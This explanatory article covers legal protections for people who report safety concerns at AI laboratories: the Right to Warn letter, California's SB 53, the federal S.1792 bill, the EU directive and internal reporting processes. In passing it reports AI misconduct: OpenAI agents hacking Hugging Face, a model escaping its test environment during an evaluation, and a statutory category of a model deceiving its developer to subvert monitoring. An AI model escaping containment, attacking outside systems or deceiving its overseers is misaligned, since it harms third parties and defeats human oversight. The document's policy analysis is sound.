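# Protected Channels for Reporting Safety Concerns at AI Laboratories

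## What reporting channels are and why AI laboratories need them

A reporting channel is a way for someone who has seen wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to tell a person or body able to act on it. AI laboratories are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their employees and contractors know things that nobody outside knows, such as how an unreleased model behaved in testing and whether the people who built its safeguards expect them to hold. Outside researchers who test the finished systems also find defects. A channel is protected when the law, or a policy that binds the company, forbids the company to punish people for using it.

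### The whistleblower and the routes for a report

A whistleblower is a person with inside knowledge who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Legal definitions tend to be narrower. The European Commission's *Whistleblower (Directive 2019/1937)* reserves the word for people who learn of breaches of EU law through their work and report them. Under that definition, an engineer who reports a dangerous but lawful model is not a whistleblower, and much of the dispute about AI laboratories concerns this gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for reporting misconduct, illegal activity, fraud "or other wrongdoing". Retaliation means any harm done to a person because of a report, from dismissal to the loss of company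 shares. A protected disclosure is a report that these safeguards cover. Whether a report qualifies usually depends on its subject, who receives it, and whether the reporter had a reasonable belief, meaning good grounds for the concern even if it later proves mistaken.

In its chapter *Scope, Definitions and Conditions for Protection*, the *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) defines three reporting routes by recipient. Internal reporting stays within the organisation, external reporting goes to the competent authorities, and public disclosure goes to the press or the public at large.

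In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, raised a concern internally by writing a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters story, he shared the memo with some board members later that year, after an outsider had hacked into OpenAI and taken details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said that the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. It later fired Aschenbrenner on disputed grounds. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, relays his claim that discussions at issue in the firing were normal practice at the company.

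*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical report to an authority. A routine evaluation reveals that a company's new model can, with a little manipulation, plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee then confidentially sends the results to a government agency. A real employee in this position could contact the California Attorney General's hotline. OpenAI (2026) lists this hotline among the outside authorities in its Raising Concerns Policy, which sets out the company's rules for staff reports.

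In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in a guest essay in *The New York Times*, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. She warned that an advertising business built on what users confide to ChatGPT could create incentives to shape their behaviour in ways that nobody yet has the tools to prevent.

According to Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, people raise concerns inside their organisation first in "the great majority of cases". It adds that where organisations punish internal reports, the bad practice typically gets worse until someone feels bound to notify the press or a government agency. The Council of the EU reasoned similarly when it negotiated the whistleblower directive. Its compromise text encouraged people to report internally first, because that resolves problems early and spares organisations unjustified damage to their reputation, but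 it gave the same protection to people who went straight to an authority.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

The demand for such protection at AI laboratories became public on 4 June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A few weeks earlier, news had broken that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign away their right to criticise it. Seven people signed the letter by name: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind. The other six signed anonymously: two former OpenAI employees and all four signatories who still worked there. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists in the field, endorsed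 the letter.

The signatories argue that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely various harms are. The companies have only weak obligations to share any of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, which the signatories believe special corporate governance structures will not change. Until governments oversee these companies effectively, the signatories say, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Yet broad confidentiality agreements bar employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company that may be ignoring those concerns. In the signatories' view, ordinary whistleblower law helps little because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks are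 not yet regulated. Some signatories also feared retaliation, given the industry's history.

They asked the companies for four commitments:

1. The company will neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by obstructing a vested economic benefit, such as shares already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can raise risk-related concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
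3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise such concerns with those same recipients and with the public, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
4. It will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The commitment on confidential information is the most far-reaching, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that nobody should release such information unnecessarily, and that concerns should go first to an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go to the public.

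According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. OpenAI (2026) dates that hotline, the Integrity Line, to April 2024, two months before the letter. OpenAI's own compliance team manages the hotline and, under the January 2026 reporting policy, decides with in-house experts whether to escalate a safety concern to senior leadership or a board committee. The policy leaves staff free to go to government bodies, but it does not set up the independent expert recipient that the letter calls for.

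Platformer expected the letter to work as a Rorschach test, with readers seeing in it whatever they already thought of the AI safety movement. That was a fair prediction, because the signatories argued about the conditions under which someone could disclose an incident, without disclosing a particular one themselves.

### The argument for protection and the objections to it

The reasoning behind the letter, which later advocates largely share, comes down to this:

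1. Staff see many dangers before outsiders do.
2. Many of these dangers break no law, so ordinary whistleblower statutes do not cover reports about them.
3. The person who reports bears the cost, while the benefit goes to the public.
4. Therefore, without further protection, people will report too little.

Bullock and Arnold argue that often the only people with the information and expertise to identify a model's risks are those who helped create it. The recitals of the *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* apply the same reasoning to ordinary goods, describing the businesses that make and distribute products as the primary source of evidence on their safety.

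Bommasani and colleagues favour whistleblower protection, but some of their points support an objection to the claim that insiders learn of dangers first. They write that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify technological harms, and that the thousands of outsiders willing to test a model far outnumber any internal team. For example, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own over long periods) hacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim announced the breach before OpenAI did. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, adds that external investigators found at least one other incident. But the piece also complains that OpenAI had kept that incident quiet for weeks, which would mean that people inside the company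 knew about it before the public did. Outsiders are good at finding harm once it has reached them, but they cannot see a bad test result on an unreleased model unless the company lets them in. The claim that insiders learn of dangers first is most plausible for dangers at this stage.

It is easier to show that many such dangers are lawful. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may clearly create a risk without violating any existing law. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, an enterprising prosecutor could perhaps win a conviction after a disaster, since some American criminal statutes are very broad. But the employee has to decide whether to report beforehand, without knowing whether the conduct is illegal. Bullock and Arnold compare this to the case of Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts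 had settled whether its practices were legal, new sites with slightly different technology had appeared and the uncertainty began again. Legislators have narrowed the gap in the law since the thirteen signed their letter, but they have not closed it. California has passed SB 53, a statute on frontier AI that protects some safety reports, and a federal bill was before Congress in August 2026.

The companies' better objection is that when no law has been broken, someone must still judge whether there is a danger, and competent people will disagree. OpenAI's policy asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it rested on good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate; if it did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." On this view, safety concerns often belong in ordinary research and launch discussions, because assessing them takes a lot of context. At OpenAI,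 an investigator looks into the facts of a misconduct allegation, whereas for a safety concern the compliance team checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information. OpenAI does not regard that check as a formal investigation.

Much of this objection seems right. It is normal for researchers to argue about whether a test result is alarming or an artefact of the test, and most such arguments need no hotline. But the objection doesn't count against protection, because someone in an ordinary technical disagreement can still have a claim not to lose their job over it, even if they are mistaken. OpenAI itself promises not to retaliate against anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention, and excludes only reports that the person knows to be false or misleading.

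A harder problem is that the company usually decides whether a dispute is just a difference of opinion. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters, in a story carried by NDTV, that staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. One worry was that most of the company's code sat in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could see the details of many unrelated projects. Some of these employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. A trade-off between speed and security looks like a question for managers. But in July 2026, according to the security firm Hacktron AI, three of its researchers broke into employees' accounts and reached internal systems, including that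 repository. The breach does not prove that the managers had decided badly given what they knew, but it makes it difficult to treat the warnings as a mere difference of opinion.

Daniel Kokotajlo is the usual example of what raising concerns can cost an employee. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. If it hadn't, he would have borne the financial loss alone, even though his warning was addressed to everyone.

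In a more recent and less clear case, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October 2026. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they allege that the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI maintains that they repeatedly broke its rules on sensitive information, and one of its research leaders wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Outsiders cannot tell from the published statements who is right, and many of the trio's former colleagues may not be able to tell either. Wang took the firings to mean that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next.

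Speaking up may be less risky than such cases suggest, for two reasons. Famous cases are a poor sample, and *Whistle-Blowing* (Near and Miceli, 1996), a review of the empirical research, treated it as an open question whether most whistleblowers suffer retaliation. AI researchers may also have more leverage than most employees. *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (Wiblin) argues that the companies are afraid of looking like the bad guys to their own staff, because that would make talent harder to hire and keep. But people decide whether to speak based on what they expect to happen, and a few conspicuous dismissals can lead them to expect retaliation, whatever its average rate. The leverage also belongs to the workforce as a whole, so it does much less for one person with an unpopular concern, and probably even less for a contractor.

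The case for reporting channels also assumes that nothing else will supply the missing information. Audits, outside evaluations and mandatory incident reports might supply it, but Bullock and Arnold replied in 2025 that the United States had mostly not required such measures. Voluntary ones have since appeared. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo may not publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. Such assessors help outsiders learn more, but they still depend on employees who feel able to talk to them.

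Bullock and Arnold also point to finance, which is already extensively regulated. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since 2012. This is decent evidence that insiders provide useful information even in a well-supervised industry, although the figure does not distinguish the effect of protection from the effect of the money.

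Bullock and Arnold concede that an overly broad whistleblower law could let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors without penalty. OpenAI still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets except in a protected disclosure. This risk is a reason to be careful about which recipients the law covers, since a confidential report to a regulator does not give secrets to a competitor.

### Permission to report and the duty to tell others

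All of this concerns when a person may report without punishment. Whether anyone must report is a separate question, which mainly concerns organisations and outside researchers who find a flaw, meaning a defect in an AI system that can cause harm. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of an image model that readily generates synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. Telling the developer is not enough, because the suppliers of the training data should check their datasets for real abuse images, and companies that built applications on the model should check whether those applications can produce the same material. Flaws also carry over from one developer's model to another's, and techniques that defeat the safeguards of one language model have worked on many others. Bommasani and colleagues therefore call for a mechanism to route such findings to everyone who may need to act.

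An employee may be free to report an incident that the company has no obligation to disclose, and a company may owe a warning to organisations its systems have harmed even if no employee has complained. After the hacks of summer 2026, OpenAI began reviewing its agents' activity and notifying the affected organisations, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that disclosure had been slower than the company would have liked. A legal duty to disclose can also extend employees' protection. California's general whistleblower statute protects reports about violations of law, so once a legislature requires laboratories to report an incident, that statute also protects an employee who reveals that a laboratory concealed one.

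## Who is protected, and for which concerns

A whistleblower can go unprotected because the law does not cover the concern or because it does not cover the person raising it. The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of the existing rules. An OpenAI model in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's systems. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had identified the risk beforehand, believed that it endangered the public and told a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether current American law would protect that employee. Much depends on what the employee reports, where they work and whether the laboratory employs them directly.

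### Reports that a company has broken the law

Most American whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct. California Labor Code section 1102.5 forbids employers in every industry from retaliating against employees who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company. It covers violations of federal, state and local rules, according to *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold's (2025) comments on an early version of the state's expert report on frontier AI.

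This statute offers little protection to an engineer who warns that a model may escape, because testing a powerful model in a weak enclosure is not in itself illegal, and the break-in, which would be illegal, has not happened yet.

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, made section 1102.5 more useful by creating new legal duties that a company can breach. It applies to frontier developers, those that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, have heavier duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one, though the number has probably grown since.

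A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and make no materially false or misleading statements about such risk. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of these duties, whatever their job. The Institute for Law & AI notes that employees can therefore correct a company's claims about its own safety framework for the first time, at least before the authorities. If a laboratory had publicly called its precautions against escape sound while its own tests showed the opposite, the engineer could report the false statement.

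One kind of critical safety incident can occur before anyone is hurt. If a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and this demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk, the developer must report it, unless the deception happened in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. An engineer who saw a model do this, and had good reason to think the company was hiding it, would be reporting a breach of law.

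Section 1102.5 does not protect an engineer who warns about what a model might do if the company has made no false statement, followed its framework and hidden no incident. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of their risk assessments, but it does not require a company to report to the office that a danger exists.

### Catastrophic risk under SB 53

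SB 53 fills part of this gap with a separate clause, Labor Code section 1107.1. In FindLaw's copy of the section, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information disclosed shows a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, arising from a catastrophic risk. No one need have broken a law. But "catastrophic risk" has a technical meaning, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces. Taken together, the two sections require the engineer to have good grounds for believing all of the following:

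1. The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety.
2. The danger comes from a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
3. All of that harm would arise from a single incident.
4. In that incident the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

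The escape of a model under test fits the last of these conditions exactly. The engineer would have more difficulty showing that the harm is large enough. If they expect the model to break into one outside company, they would need grounds for thinking that the damage could pass $1 billion, perhaps because many other organisations depend on that company's software. An engineer might be able to argue this, but few could do so with confidence on the day they notice a hole in the test environment.

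The Institute for Law & AI expects the threshold to deter people from reporting, since the harm from a novel AI risk is hard to calculate. It also finds no precedent for a threshold of more than fifty deaths. The single-incident condition could exclude a model that threatened hundreds of lives at different times and through separate channels. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so however many people might die, the definition excludes the danger that criminals will direct a model to attack hospitals.

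Two features make the test easier to meet. SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but sets no minimum probability. The engineer also has to show only that they had reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not that the catastrophe would have happened.

### "Substantial and specific" danger

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses a wider test. It covers government employees who reasonably believe that they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this wording for decades and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the federal appeals court that hears many of these cases considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and what kind it was. There is no minimum number of victims, but a disclosure can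 still fail the test if the danger is remote or rests on a long chain of assumptions.

Some states apply similar wording to private companies. The Institute for Law & AI describes New York's general whistleblower law, Labor Law section 740, as covering substantial and specific risks to public health and safety, including significant harm to a single person. Bullock and Arnold quote an Illinois statute that protects an employee with a "good faith belief" that an activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues present New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct, but Illinois is another. Bullock and Arnold also cite a 2025 Colorado bill that would have protected AI employees who reported a substantial risk to public safety or security, whether or not the developer had broken any law.

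The main federal proposal for AI is the US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S.1792. It would protect reports of an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability", and the two definitions work quite differently.

An AI violation is either a violation of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second category covers a *failure to respond* to a danger, which is narrower than the protection for disclosing a danger that supporters, including Sayidali and colleagues, usually describe. If the engineer finds the weakness and reports it the same day, before any manager has had a chance to act, there is arguably no failure yet. The engineer could reply that running the test at all was an inappropriate response to a known danger, and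 a court might well agree, but the bill doesn't define "appropriately". SB 53 is broader on this one point, since a covered employee may report the danger itself without having to believe that the company has handled it badly.

An AI security vulnerability is any lapse in security that "could potentially allow" somebody to acquire emerging AI technology, by theft or other means. "Emerging" here means roughly as capable as the state of the art, or more so. The definition does not require danger to the public or a failure to respond, so an engineer who saw that the hole in the test environment would also let an intruder copy the model could report it straight away. But the definition covers people acquiring the technology, not a model getting out, so an engineer worried only about what the model might do would have to rely instead on the definition of an AI violation.

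### Reasonable belief

Both SB 53 and S.1792 protect people whose concerns turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds for them. SB 53 requires "reasonable cause to believe", and S.1792, the federal bill, covers what a person "reasonably believes" to be a vulnerability or violation. Under either, the person needs grounds that would persuade a sensible colleague with the same information. Logs that show a model testing the limits of its enclosure would be good grounds, even if a later inquiry found that the enclosure would have held. A general feeling that a model is too powerful would probably not be enough.

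Good faith is an easier standard to meet than reasonable belief because it depends on honesty. An engineer who was sincere but careless might act in good faith without having a reasonable belief. The Illinois statute uses the good-faith standard, as does the federal law that protects railway workers who report a hazardous condition. People sometimes treat the two standards as the same. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, writes that S.1792 would require whistleblowers only to act in good faith, but the bill's wording is "reasonably believes".

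Under SB 53, a covered employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous internal process that large developers must provide, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection against retaliation. As the Institute for Law & AI describes, a company could therefore identify and punish an employee who filed an honest report on thin evidence, and the employee would have no claim under the new section.

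The belief must also cover every part of the legal test, so being right about the technical problem may not be enough. Under SB 53, the engineer needs good grounds for thinking both that the model will escape and that the escape could cause harm on the scale the statute describes. Under the federal bill, they would need good grounds for thinking that the company had failed to respond properly.

SB 53's reasonable-belief standard applies to the information that a covered employee discloses. It does not protect a person who reasonably but wrongly believes they are a covered employee.

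### Employees, contractors and former staff

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, reports that this definition was added in the last weeks before the bill passed, when Scott Wiener, the state senator behind it, made or accepted amendments while negotiating with industry. The amendments restricted both who qualified and which problems they could report. Winshell says the final wording excludes thousands of low- and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers, temporary workers, outside partners and board members. The state's expert panel had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

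It is unclear how many employees remain covered. The Institute for Law & AI describes a broad and a narrow reading of the definition. One type of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to loss of property. Everyone who works on information security helps to manage that risk, so on the broad reading the definition could cover a substantial share of a laboratory's staff. On the narrow reading, it could cover only the safety team, or only those members who deal with catastrophic risk. The Institute thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, but a court may have to decide. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the definition as unprecedented and a high bar.

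An engineer who runs the evaluation in our example would almost certainly qualify as a covered employee, but a colleague who maintains the computing cluster and notices that the test machines can reach the internet might not. Both would keep their rights under section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly preserves for employees who are not covered. Those rights extend only to reports of legal violations, so if the colleague is not covered, the warning would be protected only if it also revealed a violation.

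Contractors have less protection because both California sections cover only employees. The Institute for Law & AI considers this a serious omission because AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). SB 53 also doesn't protect firms that provide evaluations.

Contractors may still have some protection, since one who works full-time for one company over a long period could argue in court that they are really an employee. Employers' lawyers seem to take this possibility seriously. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises AI developers to check that their service providers and contractors adopt compliant practices, because California defines "employee" broadly and has rules on joint employers. But a freelance tester deciding whether to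 report cannot count on a court accepting that argument years later.

The original text of S.1792, a bill before the US Congress, defines a "covered individual" to include current and former employees and independent contractors, but commentators disagree about whether the bill covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues say a later version extended protection to them, which implies that the original did not. Loose summaries may have caused the confusion. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) first describes the bill as protecting current and former employees, and mentions contractors only further down.

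A gap remains for people who work at a laboratory but are on another firm's payroll. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the covered individual for work. If an evaluation company sends one of its employees to a laboratory as a tester, the bill would protect the tester from retaliation by the evaluation company. On a literal reading, though, the laboratory is not the tester's employer, so the bill might not stop the laboratory from excluding the tester from future projects. The bill's internal reporting clause has the same limit, because it protects only reports to people within the tester's own employer. A court could read the definitions more broadly, or drafters could close the gap by adding a line to the bill.

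Covering former staff matters because many people speak only after they leave, and because a company can still harm them by withholding shares or warning off other employers. The federal bill explicitly covers them and forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". SB 53's definition of a covered employee does not mention them.

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects the widest range of people. Besides employees, it covers the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, former workers, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also protects relatives who might face retaliation at work because of the report. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this would matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI.

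The directive is narrower in the concerns it covers than in the people it protects. It covers reports of a breach of EU law, or of a well-founded suspicion that one is very likely to occur, but not reports of a danger that involves no such breach. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the directive to infringements of that Act, starting on 2 August 2026 under the text adopted in 2024. To be protected, an engineer in Europe would therefore have to connect the unsafe test to a duty that the AI Act or another EU law imposes on the laboratory. A freelancer who made the same report would have the same protection.

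### The federal bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced S.1792 on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, including Democrat Chris Coons. AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* records that a companion bill was introduced in the House of Representatives the same day. The Senate sent Grassley's bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, later wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office.

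In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried a faster route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, but it did not get one. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that a motion to move towards debate on the Senate's defence bill failed on 14 July, 50 to 46, and that the Senate had not returned to the bill by mid-November. The House had passed its own version in July by four votes, and committee staff from the two chambers were negotiating a compromise.

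In the same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a second proposal, a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It contained whistleblower protections, safety duties for the largest developers and a three-year block on state laws about AI model development (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. They put the safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). According to Trahan's office, that bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. This could affect whistleblowers too, because the protection for reports of catastrophic risk is part of California's law. By November, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only less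 strict state laws, possibly without Obernolte's support.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass S.1792 by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a roll-call vote if no senator objects. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 still listed the bill as pending on 5 November.

The defence bill was also unfinished at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push from both parties to include chip export limits in the final text. It was still undecided whether that text would also include the whistleblower amendment. If the negotiators leave it out, the sponsors have very little time, because pending bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. They could reintroduce S.1792 in the next Congress, where Coons's party will hold both chambers.

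### One warning under each test

The table applies each test to the same example, in which an engineer reports that a model may escape its test environment, before any harm has occurred. In this example, the engineer works where the relevant law applies and reports to a recipient recognised by that law. The last column covers a different report, in which an employee says only that the laboratory skipped a step in its own safety policy and has no evidence of a particular danger.

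| Test | Engineer on the laboratory's staff | Independent contractor | Breach of company policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of law: California Labor Code section 1102.5 | No, unless the report also reveals a violation, such as a false public statement about the risk | No, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee | Yes, if the policy is part of a framework that SB 53 obliges the company to follow; otherwise no |
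| Catastrophic risk: SB 53 | Yes, for a covered employee with good grounds to expect harm above the threshold | No, with the same exception | Yes, for a covered employee, if the policy is part of such a framework; otherwise no |
| Failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger: S.1792, not yet law | Yes, with good grounds to believe that the company has failed to respond properly | Yes, on the same condition | No, unless the lapse also breaks federal law or exposes advanced AI technology to theft |
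| Substantial and specific danger: New York Labor Law section 740 | Probably, if an escape would endanger public health or safety | Probably, on the same condition | No, unless the lapse also breaks a law |
| Breach of EU law: Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | Only if the unsafe test breaches EU law or is very likely to | Same as for staff | Only if the lapse also breaches EU law |
| Serious risk combined with a breach of company policy: no existing statute | Only if the test also departs from the policy | Depends on whom the statute covers | No, because there must also be a serious risk |

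The entries for New York are the least certain. An escaped model that steals data might do great damage without endangering anyone's health or physical safety, and it is unclear how a court would classify that. S.1792 partly avoids the problem because it also covers dangers to national security.

### The case for a broad test and the case against

The last row of the table comes from an argument over the California expert report. The draft's example of a danger that breaks no law was conduct that creates serious risk and violates company policy. Bullock and Arnold worried that legislators would treat the policy violation as a requirement, which they argued would be highly unusual and would backfire. If employees were protected only when their company broke its own rules, a company with strict rules would expose itself to many protected reports and one with vague rules to hardly any, so a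 cautious legal department would have reason to promise less.

This argument is strong against requiring a breach of policy for protection, but weaker against treating a breach as one of several sufficient grounds. SB 53 comes close to the second approach by legally obliging large developers to follow their published frameworks. Some of the bad incentive remains, since a company can still reduce its exposure by publishing a less demanding framework, but it must publish one and give reasons for material changes. Employees also benefit, because comparing what the company promised with what it did is far easier than estimating whether an accident would injure more than fifty people.

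The final expert report kept the example, but only to illustrate a danger that involves no lawbreaking. Winshell writes that the panel firmly favored protecting a broad range of people, and quotes its hope of "stronger accountability benefits".

Employers have reasons to prefer narrow rules, and the late amendments to SB 53 suggest that they pushed for such rules. Words such as "substantial" and "appropriately" have no fixed meaning in AI safety, so a company that dismisses a poor performer who once sent a worried email about a model could face a lawsuit whose outcome neither side can predict. If everyone can report everything, agencies may also overlook serious reports among the many weak ones. The Institute for Law & AI, which generally favors broader protection, grants that people whose jobs involve critical safety incidents are likely to make better-informed reports than others.

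These drawbacks are real, but SB 53 shows that a narrow rule can still be unclear. Neither the engineer nor the company can be sure who counts as a covered employee or whether an accident would pass the threshold. The uncertainty is now mostly about estimating casualties and interpreting a job description, rather than about the word "substantial." Courts have at least interpreted "substantial and specific danger," though their decisions concern government employees and don't address AI.

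A protected report has a limited legal effect, which should ease some of the worry about floods of reports. The company may not punish the person for making it, but the laboratory does not have to stop the test and the agency does not have to open an investigation. When an engineer with reasonable grounds turns out to be wrong, usually some time is spent on checking and someone who made an honest mistake keeps their job. An accident could happen, however, if an engineer who is right keeps quiet because they cannot estimate the casualties. This difference favours a broad test of danger, provided that the reports go to people who can keep secrets and sort the strong from the weak. Bullock and Arnold proposed a dedicated government office or hotline for this purpose, partly because it would reassure companies about their trade secrets.

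The case for including contractors is simpler because it does not require anyone to settle how dangerous a model must be. An outside tester hired to look for ways a model could escape is as well placed as any employee to find one. The argument that narrow coverage produces better-informed reports therefore supports protecting the tester, since the quality of a report depends on the work a person does rather than their type of contract.

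## Reporting inside the laboratory

An engineer who fears that a model will escape its test environment may first warn the company, through a manager, a hotline, a compliance office or a board committee. Someone then has to get the warning to a person who can stop the test, and protect the engineer from retaliation.

### The stages of a sound process

A sound internal channel has eight stages, each of which guards against a different failure:

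1. Someone outside the engineer's own team receives the report. If every route ran through the team's manager, a manager who wanted the test finished could bury it.
2. The recipient acknowledges the report within days. Otherwise the engineer cannot tell whether it went astray, and may give up or take it elsewhere.
3. Before assigning the case, the recipient checks for conflicts of interest, so that nobody investigates their own decision.
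4. An investigator outside the reporting line collects the logs and interviews the people involved. Someone whose promotion depends on the head of the project has a reason to find nothing.
5. The investigator tells the engineer what they found and what the company will do. To the engineer, silence looks the same whether the company is fixing the hole or ignoring it.
6. Serious or unresolved cases go to the board of directors. Without this stage, executives can accept a danger that the directors never hear about.
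7. The company keeps a record of the report, the evidence and the decision. Five similar warnings from five teams may otherwise look like isolated complaints, and nobody can later establish who knew what.
8. Some weeks after the case closes, someone asks how managers have treated the engineer since. A patient manager can wait for the file to close before moving the engineer to a dull project.

Investigating a report before acting on it suits a finished event, such as a false statement in a published document, better than a danger that is still growing. If a model being tested might escape within hours, the person who receives the report needs the power to pause the test before anyone investigates. OpenAI's reporting policy, the most detailed that any leading laboratory has published, has no provision for suspending the disputed work during a review.

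Anonymity also makes some stages harder, because the investigator needs a way to question someone they cannot identify. Hotline software usually solves this with a private mailbox, where the reporter can log in with a password to read questions and add documents.

### What the law requires of the channel

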